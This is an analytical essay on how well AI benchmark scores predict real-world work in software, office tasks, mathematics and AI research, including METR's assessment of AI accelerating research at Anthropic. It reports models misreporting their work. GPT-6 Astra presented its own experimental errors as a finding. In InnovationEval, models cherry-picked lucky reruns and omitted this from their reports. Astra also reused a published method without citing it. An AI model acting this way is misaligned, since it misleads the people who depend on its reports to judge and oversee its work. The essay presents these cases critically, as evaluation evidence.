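Nearly the same model can score very differently on two coding benchmarks. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that the newer Fable 5.1 solved 38.8% of tasks from companies' private code, which isn't on the public internet and follows each company's own rules about billing, taxes and how to write programs. But the second benchmark has only ten tasks, and nobody has shown that the two are equally hard, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from unfamiliar code.

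Neither test includes a human developer, although most developers in 2025 used AI as an assistant. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced developers working on code they knew well. According to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, they took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. METR's later estimates are too unreliable to show how much current tools help. The trial is poor evidence about the tools of late 2026, but it is a good reason not to rely on people's own impressions of how much time AI saves them.

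*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at several stages of software development. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The data cover three generations of tools from 2022 to 2026: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the estimates for developers who adopted all three.

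| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

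Demirer and colleagues think that human work is holding back the later stages. Someone still has to review the code and decide whether to release it, and extra code is of little use without that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort. A simple version of this kind of model, with equal weight on each input, is:

Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

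Here *Y* is the finished output, *A* is the code AI helps produce and *H* is human effort at the next stage. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. If human effort then stays at 1, doubling *A* raises *Y* to about 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it only to 1.26.

This explanation could hold even if AI code is good. But if the code needed more review because it was worse, part of the shortfall would reflect the AI's ability. The researchers could measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and had no data on software that companies build for internal use, where results might differ.

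### Other kinds of office work

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short reports and planning research, according to *The Epoch Brief* of October 2026. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would get, but only one attempt and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. Astra had recently done well on a more conventional test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer.

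In one of Epoch's tasks, Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable made a chart too crowded to read easily, although it had many examples of Epoch's style. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

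Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met Epoch's standard for employees. This is strong evidence that a record index score does not mean a model can replace Epoch's staff. It is weaker evidence about other workplaces, since the tasks came from one small research organisation. The standard is also demanding for a single attempt, because managers often ask human employees to revise their work.

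Broader tests cover more occupations, but their results depend heavily on which tasks they include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise benchmarks such as OpenAI's GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, law and finance. They deliberately left out government and real estate. An employer therefore can't use an average score on either kind of test to work out what share of a particular job an AI can do. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, led Kan and colleagues' rankings but did poorly at software engineering.

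Another test, the Remote Labor Index, consists of 240 real freelance projects. In 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of them and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. People still quote these results, but they are not evidence about what agents can do at the end of 2026.

### Why good scores did not always lead to good work

A test may leave out parts of the job, as the bar exam does. Mollick points out that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs. If a job also involves, say, visiting a building site or calming an angry customer, a model could do the computer work perfectly and still be unable to do the job, and better performance on the existing test would not help.

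Tests also supply context that workers have to find for themselves. A doctor, for example, often starts with incomplete information that changes over time. In a 2024 study that Raman and colleagues describe, Hager and other researchers moved models from medical licensing exams to cases based on real hospital records. Performance fell by up to 15%, even though no patient or doctor took part in the conversation.

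A better set-up removes some of this difficulty. The Stanford students kept the same model but improved the instructions and software around it, and the share of requirements it met on Harvey's legal tasks rose from 40% to 69%.

People can get less value from an AI by trusting it too little or too much. The Kenyan officers often rejected good advice, but students in a small trial of emergency training seem to have trusted the model too much. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* reports that in 3 of 18 scenarios, every team with a language model chose a wrong answer, while the other teams generally did better. Students with the model also talked to each other less and often left decisions to it.

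Experience with the work may help people avoid both mistakes. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* (2026) describes a study of programmers up to the end of 2024, in which only experienced programmers became more productive with AI. Beginners used it for more of their code but hardly benefited.

Organisations may also need to change contracts, train staff or decide who is responsible for mistakes before they benefit from a capable model. Slow adoption therefore doesn't prove that AI isn't good enough. A law firm that has never tried a model has learned nothing about how well the model drafts contracts. If the firm tried it on real contracts and lawyers kept having to rewrite the drafts, that would be evidence of a weakness in the model. Rapid adoption doesn't prove ability either, since firms can buy tools that disappoint them.

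Lack of ability is the most likely explanation when the other causes are absent. Astra had the tools and background it needed for Epoch's experiment, and no human user interfered, but it still mistook its own error for a discovery. The medical models' 56% score on what a patient should do is another example, because they had all the facts and worked alone.

Most real cases involve several causes, and researchers can separate them only by changing one thing at a time. If doctors' questions produce better answers than patients' questions, the wording matters. If the model's answer is right but the patient's decision is wrong, a stronger model may not help much unless it also explains its answers better.

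### When test scores were a good guide

Tests have often been better at predicting which model will do best than whether it will do well enough. Fable 5.1 and Astra, the leaders on Epoch's office tasks, were also among the strongest models on Epoch's general index. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which had recently set a record on the same index, did best of 18 models, completing 69.6% of simulated nine-hour workdays. Thirteen of the models completed fewer than 20%. An employer could have used the index to choose Fable, but not to work out how much supervision it would need.

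Scores also predict performance at work better when the work closely resembles the test and someone can easily check the result. Epoch's evaluation included a simple chart-making task until Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates this kind of chart-making in its daily work.

People and AI can also work well together on a narrow task. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study in which people working with AI screened cancer patients' records for possible entry into clinical trials. They were as accurate as people working without AI, and much faster. The paper also cites a review of 52 studies of human–AI teams in health care. The review found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

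Better models led software developers to produce more at the stage of work closest to what coding benchmarks measure. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects on output followed the timing of major model launches. Coding scores predicted changes in the amount of code reasonably well, but they were poor predictors of how many finished products people would release or use.

### Have the gaps narrowed?

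The best models have improved quickly on legal tasks. Todd (2026) writes in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, could not complete any of Harvey's tasks, while GPT-6.2 could complete about 16% by November. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) lists a higher score of 27.08% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 19 November. The March and November figures appear to come from different versions of the test, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

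Todd argues that people often confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. His example is Ken Griffin, who runs a large hedge fund and called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026. Four months later, Griffin said that AI agents were doing in hours or days what had taken people with advanced finance degrees weeks or months. This is one executive's impression, and METR's trial showed how unreliable such impressions can be. But Griffin had recently been dismissive of AI, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation.

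The software figures show that work can improve while the gap between the test and the outcome grows. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the earliest tools raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. The newer tools were more useful, but a smaller share of the extra coding reached users: the percentage increase in releases fell from 28% of the increase in commits to 17%.

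The trials can't show whether the gap has since narrowed for patients, because they used models available by mid-2025. Newer models may be better at asking for missing facts and explaining their advice, but how much they help will still depend on whether people follow it.

When a researcher at Epoch tried to hand over his own tasks to AI in February 2026, it failed all of them. By October, the best models met, on average, about two-thirds of the requirements on a different and larger set of tasks. That average excludes the chart-making task, which Epoch removed once a model could usually do it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, its average score will understate how much of the staff's work AI can do.

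## Does success in mathematics carry over to AI research and other fields?

In mid-2025, AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In November 2026, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, then arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Many people now treat mathematics as a preview of what AI will do elsewhere, starting with AI research itself. They are reasoning from how fast AI improved at mathematics, so their argument depends on what made that progress so fast.

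### What AI proved in 2026

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in paper titles and abstracts. AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four. In the same six months, they resolved 95 of the top 300, which would have taken more than 25 years at the earlier rate of about 1% a year.

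AI solved prominent problems as well as obscure ones. Five of the 95 were among the ten most discussed, and further down the list the success rate hardly depended on rank. Explicit counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim, made up a fifth of the AI results in Binder's top 300, compared with a quarter of the results that people had obtained over the previous decade. This suggests that language models were not mainly good at finding counterexamples, as some had speculated earlier in the year.

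Counts of solved problems leave out the failures. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it attempted, and solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. This is still an impressive result, because failures in mathematics cost little. Each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing, and a program can check any proof written in a formal language. A law firm that received 4,000 memos, 6% of them excellent, would have to pay lawyers to find the good ones.

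### Patel's case for AI research

Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 relies partly on the speed of progress in mathematics, but Patel also argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI does best. The argument has four main steps:

1. AI solves well-defined mathematical problems largely through persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.
2. Much of the progress in AI research comes, or could come, from the same kind of work.
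3. AI companies want methods that work and care little about theory for its own sake, so a weakness at developing new theories matters less there than in mathematics.
4. AI will therefore soon match the best human AI researchers, and the progress it then makes will bring it to expert level in every other field.

This analogy is better than most because it is based on a cause of success in mathematics and a reason to expect the same cause in AI research.

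The mathematical record supports the first step fairly well. OpenAI's model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone proved the hypothesis itself. Leech and colleagues note that the paper introduces a new technique but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. An OpenAI system also showed persistence, working for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Binder estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the computing cost $2.7 million, compared with an average of about $110 for nine other problems.

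Patel's example of the second step is the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Researchers introduced it in 2017, but many already knew that attention, its central component, helped networks handle long sequences. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A tireless system that knew the whole literature might well have done so. But hindsight makes the search look shorter than it was. We can now pick out the few ideas that led to the transformer, but a researcher in 2015 would also have had to reject the combinations that didn't work.

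The third step seems right about what companies want. A change that makes training cheaper is valuable to them even if nobody understands why it works, while mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. But companies need useful models, and a better score doesn't always mean a more useful one, so someone still has to notice when a score has stopped measuring anything useful.

### Answering questions and asking them

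In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that eminent mathematicians once spent something like half their working lives on calculation, which machines took over in the twentieth century. Software has since taken over most of the routine work of rearranging formulas. Ord thinks machines will take over proof next, but that this will leave the more important work of asking the right questions and opening new fields, as mathematicians did when they developed probability theory.

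Even a very fast prover could not find the interesting mathematical statements by trying everything. There are about 10^136 possible 80-character lines using 50 symbols, and even without the nonsense, which is most of them, far too many remain to try. Ord points out that a machine able to prove any true statement in a microsecond would still never reach the interesting ones unless it could go almost straight to them. Human mathematicians can do this, and Ord sees very little evidence either way about whether AI can. Nobody has a good test of this skill, so developers also have no reliable way to reward it in training.

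Ord accepts that AI may learn very quickly to ask good questions. The essay, from August 2026, predates the largest results, but those results were answers to questions that people had already asked.

Patel replies that Ord's observation can support the opposite conclusion, because AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without being able to ask powerful questions. Patel adds that working through a long list of well-defined problems would be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

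This is a good reply to the claim that AI must be able to ask deep questions before it can do important work, but it is less convincing as a reason to think that AI research can do without such questions. Even if the overall goal is clear, someone has to choose what to try. If a training method has 20 settings with five options each, there are about 95 trillion versions of it (5^20), and researchers have to run an experiment to find out how well any one of them works. An AI researcher therefore needs to be good at guessing which experiments are worth running, but doesn't need to invent a new branch of mathematics.

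### Choosing experiments

Researchers call this kind of judgement research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It tested AIs on the last two abilities with eight unpublished AI research tasks, including selecting training data and predicting human preferences. The AI being tested decided which experiments to run but wrote no code. A second AI, the same in every attempt, ran them and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

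The human baseline is much stronger than in most studies. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature before attempting the tasks. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding AI and the same limits as the models. The baseline for each task is the best expert attempt, not the average.

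The main measure compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

Since December 2025, the best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, measured against the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends can differ because a small lead in score can save a lot of computing. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 10 points to everyone's score. A model that is always 10 points ahead of the expert then reaches any given score in half the time, a model 20 points ahead in a quarter, and a model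 30 points ahead in an eighth. Steady gains in score would make the multiplier double repeatedly, so the three-month figure doesn't mean that AI's research results are improving that fast.

TasteVal also offers some evidence about Patel's second step. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the existing literature, and it found none with a newly invented component. The same was true of the experts. About 72% of their submissions combined known components, 20% adjusted a known recipe, and 8% changed a component significantly. On problems of this size, good human researchers also work mostly by combining existing ideas. It is harder to say whether this is also true of the discoveries that matter most to AI companies, since 40 hours on one chip is very little by their standards.

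The tasks were easy to check, too. The models could ask for a score at any time, and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of the tasks without letting the models see their scores or find out how the scoring worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores. Still, halving is a plausible estimate of how much an AI's multiplier falls when it has to judge its own progress.

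### Choosing problems

None of this tests the first part of research taste, picking a problem worth solving. The studies that do test it measure how often models agree with people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to judge 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their judgments with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the estimated agreement between researchers was 77%. Chance agreement is 50%, so the model was 10 points above chance, about 37% of the researchers' 27-point advantage.

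In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as of 2025, asked them to propose new work, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The models came close to the human communities in their broad directions but fell far behind in their concrete approaches.

Agreement is an imperfect measure of taste. A model that proposed a good method nobody had thought of would get no credit in IdeaTaste, and the researchers in TASTE may have preferred the wrong proposals. But a model with excellent taste would be unlikely to disagree with experienced researchers this often, so the results are some evidence of a real weakness. They are also evidence that Ord's distinction applies outside mathematics, since models did much better against experts when someone else had chosen the problem.

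### Inventing a method

Epoch AI tried a more demanding test, called InnovationEval, in which an AI had to carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and told each to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. For comparison, Epoch used a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen that paper or had internet access.

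Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar training times and excluded what Sol had gained from reruns. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable's method brought no improvement.

The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the best score of any model by rebuilding part of the method, though it didn't mention the source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

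A single published method is a high standard for comparison because journals and conferences mostly publish methods that worked. Many human teams with 3,000 hours of chip time would also fail to find a method that worked. InnovationEval shows that these models could not reliably produce a good new method on demand, but we would need to give human researchers the same assignment to know how far behind the models were.

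The models' reports are more worrying than their scores. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the ones that happened to score well. Fable's notes described this as a way "to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

If a method is useless and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single run will show no gain on average, but the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true value. Anyone who sees only the best run will think the method works. TasteVal has a milder version of this problem. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

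AI research differs from mathematics in a way that Patel's argument does not account for. If a proof in a formal language has a mistake, the checking program will reject it however often the AI submits it. But if the AI repeats a noisy experiment enough times, some result will eventually favour a useless method. Persistence, which helps AI so much in mathematics, can then produce false discoveries, and people have to check the work. Developers could reduce the problem by requiring several runs with different random starting points, but this makes each test more expensive, and an AI that can get misleadingly good results through repetition may find other ways to get them.

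### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Despite these weaknesses, AI is speeding up AI research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

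The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, Anthropic would still have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution (1.9 minus 80% of 0.9).

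Other analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. Outsiders can't easily choose between these figures. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company reaches a threshold of dramatic acceleration when it progresses at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings already put Anthropic over this threshold. In its stock-market filing, the company said only that it might reach it imminently. But the threshold is for overall progress, while much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so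 the findings may not show whether Anthropic has reached it.

AI could double a laboratory's speed without inventing one good training method. If AI makes 60% of a team's work ten times faster and leaves the other 40% unchanged, a project that used to take 100 days takes 46, and the team is about 2.2 times as fast. The AI could do this by writing code, running experiments and fixing errors, while people still decide what to try and whether to believe the results.

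In this example, even an AI that did its 60% of the work instantly would save only six more days. To speed up the work by much more than a factor of 2.5, it would have to take over some of what people still do. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so AI may already be taking over some of that work. But METR's current estimate doesn't show this, because a laboratory can reach a factor of two without it.

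TasteVal and InnovationEval also set different tasks. In TasteVal, the researchers supplied a problem, a score and a second AI to write the code, and the models had to find good experiments. In InnovationEval, the models also had to supply the idea, and to do well they needed a method comparable to a published one. InnovationEval's main results also come from slightly older models. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, and they expect to repeat the test as new models appear.

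Patel's first three steps therefore have support, at least where someone has defined the problem and the result is easy to measure. The fourth is much less certain. It depends on AI either also learning to invent methods, choose problems and judge noisy evidence, or making enough progress without these abilities. Results in mathematics support the second possibility more than many people would have expected, because AI has solved many famous problems with little evidence that it can pose them.

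### Does training on mathematics improve other skills?

The most direct way to find out whether learning mathematics improves other skills is to train a model on mathematics alone and test it on other subjects before and after.

Huan and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other fields in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first compared more than 20 openly available models trained to reason on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. The researchers then trained versions of Qwen3-14B using only mathematics problems. The versions trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other fields, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities.

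The same subject can therefore help or harm a model's other skills, depending on how the model learns it. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal workings and its choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens things the model already does some of the time, such as checking a step, which can be useful elsewhere. Imitation pushes the model towards someone else's way of writing, whether or not it suits other tasks.

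These experiments used a small model by the standards of late 2026, and showed only that mathematical training can help with other tasks that researchers know how to score. They provide little evidence about whether such training would help a model choose a research problem or notice that a course is dull. Training on research itself raises the same doubt, since it is unclear whether a model that learned to do well on one hard-to-check test would do better on another.

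There is also some indirect evidence that skills carry over between fields. Binder writes that AI companies justify nearly all their spending on training by the value of coding and other commercial work, and that skill at mathematics is largely a side effect. If so, skills have transferred from other work to mathematics, though people usually discuss transfer in the other direction. But companies have also trained their models on mathematics directly, so nobody outside them can say how much of the mathematical skill came from other training.

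Experimental taste seems similar. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training their models for it directly, so it may be improving along with general ability. Among models released since December 2025, the multiplier in TasteVal doubled with every 4.6-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This fits the general factor found across benchmarks, but it doesn't show which kinds of training caused the improvement.

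### Worse, or slower to improve?

Todd argues that AI is improving quickly at skills such as judgement and creativity, and that it is just a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. He is replying to sceptics, who often say that AI is improving only at verifiable tasks and that these skills will therefore hold it back. He accepts that AI may be improving more slowly than average at a few kinds of task, including creative writing, conceptual reasoning and research taste.

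One of Todd's best examples is a test by the nonprofit Redwood Research, which uses more than a thousand arguments from philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Human experts rate each argument, and a model does well if its ratings are close to theirs. Models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Todd also cites a newspaper quiz in which readers preferred AI-generated prose to prose by famous authors more than half the time, and reports that books with a substantial share of AI-generated text now bring in about 10% of book revenue.

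These examples show that AI is improving well beyond mathematics and code, but some are weaker evidence than they seem. Sales of AI-written books may have grown because the books are cheap to produce. Choosing the better of two short passages is much easier than judging a novel. Plotting progress on any task requires a way to score it, so collections of such plots tend to cover tasks that are easier to check. AI may also be improving at the tasks that are hardest to verify, but those tasks will rarely appear in the evidence.

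In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI a transformative technology but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than the speed of technical progress does.

Todd and Kapoor and colleagues seem to disagree about the facts, but a growing gap in performance is compatible with a constant delay. Suppose that ability at verifiable tasks doubles every year, and that ability at open-ended tasks follows exactly two years behind:

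V(t) = 2^t and U(t) = 2^(t − 2)

In year 2, the two abilities are 4 and 1, a gap of 3 points. In year 5, they are 32 and 8, a gap of 24. Both the gap and open-ended ability have grown eightfold, and open-ended ability is still two years behind. Someone who measured the gap only in points would conclude that open-ended ability was falling further behind, even though the lag in years hasn't changed.

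To decide between the two views, we would need to know whether the delay itself is getting longer. TasteVal offers a little evidence. When the researchers withheld the score, the newer model kept 49% of its multiplier and the older one kept 40%, so there is no sign that the newer model depended more on seeing its score. Losing half of the multiplier sets a model back by one doubling, which is about three months at the recent pace and 14 months at the earlier one. However, the study covered only two models and four tasks, and hiding the score is a much smaller change than asking a model to set the direction of a research programme.

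Todd thinks the delay will remain manageable because verifiability is a matter of degree. In his view, developers can use the same training methods on tasks that take longer to check, and models will also apply what they learn from easily checked tasks. He adds that finding more efficient ways for AI to learn is probably a verifiable task, so AI might do that first and then improve quickly at everything else. This argument, which is close to the last step of Patel's, requires only that AI research produce systems that can learn fields like law or medicine well, not that mathematical skill carry over to them directly.

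How quickly such systems could learn would still depend partly on the field. A program can check a proof in minutes, whereas a doctor may have to wait a year to see whether a treatment worked. A company's model could learn a great deal from the results of a million patients at once, but the company would have to wait another year to test what the model had learned. Jaffe and Sherburn make the same distinction about computing, where more chips allow more experiments in each round but more rounds require more time. An AI that learned much more from each round would need fewer of them, and good simulations might replace some of the waiting. We can learn little from mathematics about how well either would work, because mathematicians almost never have to wait for real-world results.

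## How can a claim that an ability will transfer be tested?

Forecasts such as Patel's may take years to check, but researchers can often find out within weeks whether an AI's ability transfers from one particular task to another. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a method from psychological testing for judging what a score supports. Researchers define the inference they want to draw, state the conditions under which it would hold, look for evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the claim to fit the evidence. For a claim of transfer, it also helps to predict the result in advance. Take the claim that an AI that translates novels well can also translate medicine leaflets:

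1. State both tasks and the level of success required. "The AI can translate leaflets" is too vague to be wrong. "It will translate at least 95 of 100 leaflets without an error that a pharmacist considers dangerous" could be wrong.
2. Say what should link the tasks. Here it might be knowledge of the two languages. A network of related measures can suggest other links. Without a proposed link, nobody can tell which differences between the tasks matter.
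3. List the differences that could break the link. Leaflets contain doses and drug names, and a small slip in either can do more harm than a clumsy sentence in a novel.
4. Name a result that would count against the claim, such as dangerous errors in more than five leaflets. Otherwise, its supporters can blame any failure on bad luck or poor instructions.
5. Predict the result before running the test. Once people know a result, they easily persuade themselves that they expected it.
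6. Test on tasks that nobody used to train the AI or to choose how to use it.

Listing the differences can take imagination, because an AI's success on a test may depend on a detail that nobody thought to list. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes a possible parallel in infant research. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet help another up a hill and a different puppet push it down. Nearly all then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful behaviour. In 2012, another group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the show with the helper. When they varied which shows included bouncing, the infants' choices followed the bouncing. The original lead author disputed this, but a 2024 study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference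 for the helper.

The last step matters even if the AI never trained on the test tasks. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 100 tasks, and each prompt would succeed 70% of the time in the long run. If the prompts' results vary independently, the best one will score about 79% by luck, and the team should expect it to fall to 70% on new tasks.

Keeping the test tasks secret may not be enough. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a new version of the coloured-grid puzzles, describes a model that used ARC's numbering of colours although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The designers believe that leading models have trained on many puzzles of the same kind, whether or not their developers intended it. They conclude that secret puzzles must differ in kind from the published ones to test generalization.

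### Altered questions and new ones

One of the easiest tests to run is to change a question in ways that shouldn't affect how hard it is. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They then replaced the real people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, while keeping the logic of the text. Every answer was still in the text or followed from it, except for some questions that were deliberately unanswerable.

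Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine models, answered 95.67% of the questions correctly with the real details and 92.30% with the invented ones, so its error rate rose by nearly 80%, from 4.3% to 7.7%. Familiar details therefore helped, but not mainly by letting the model recite what it remembered, since only about 2% of its wrong answers on the invented versions were the real-world answers.

The size of the drop can mislead, because a model that does badly on both versions can't drop as far. A small Llama model's score fell only 1.4 points, but it answered just 76.9% of the invented versions correctly.

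Altered questions may also be harder for everyone, so it helps to test people on them too. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and the GPT models of the time puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", then reordered the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as on the original puzzles, while the models did substantially worse. If the models had also done about as well, this would have shown that they didn't depend on the ordinary alphabet, but not that they could find analogies in other material, such as legal cases.

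Researchers can also avoid contamination by using problems written after a model's training data ends. For *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from a website where hobbyists set them for each other. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 76.7% of the sampled puzzles from 2020 or earlier, but 66.7% of those posted from May 2026, after its training data ended.

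The other models' results don't fit well with the explanation that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points lower on the new puzzles because it had memorised some of the old answers. Three of the nine models have training data that runs into June 2026, so they may have seen some of the new puzzles. If memorisation were the main cause, we would expect their scores to fall less than those of the six models that could not have seen the new puzzles. Instead they fell more, by an average of about 15 points compared with 11. The new puzzles may just be harder. There were also only 56 of them, so GPT-6.1 Sol's drop is not much larger than its standard error of about 8 points.

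Researchers recreated the ImageNet test with new photographs, and models scored about 11% to 14% worse on it, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the photographs rather than to years of tuning models to the old test, because newer models' scores fell less.

A developer's stated cutoff date can be misleading too. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* points out that the date usually refers to pre-training, and that developers may add later material in post-training. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a stated cutoff of January 2025, and the physics olympiad took place that July, but Google released the model in February 2026. Problems that appeared after the model's release are safer to use.

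These precautions can change which model looks best. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions. The models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions settled before their training cutoffs than on later ones. Their ranking on all 208 questions correlated at only 0.53 with their ranking on the 94 questions whose answers none of them could have known.

### One difference at a time

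If an AI succeeds at one task and fails at another that differs in five ways, we can't tell which difference caused the failure. Testing it on intermediate tasks that add the differences one at a time can show at which step it starts to fail.

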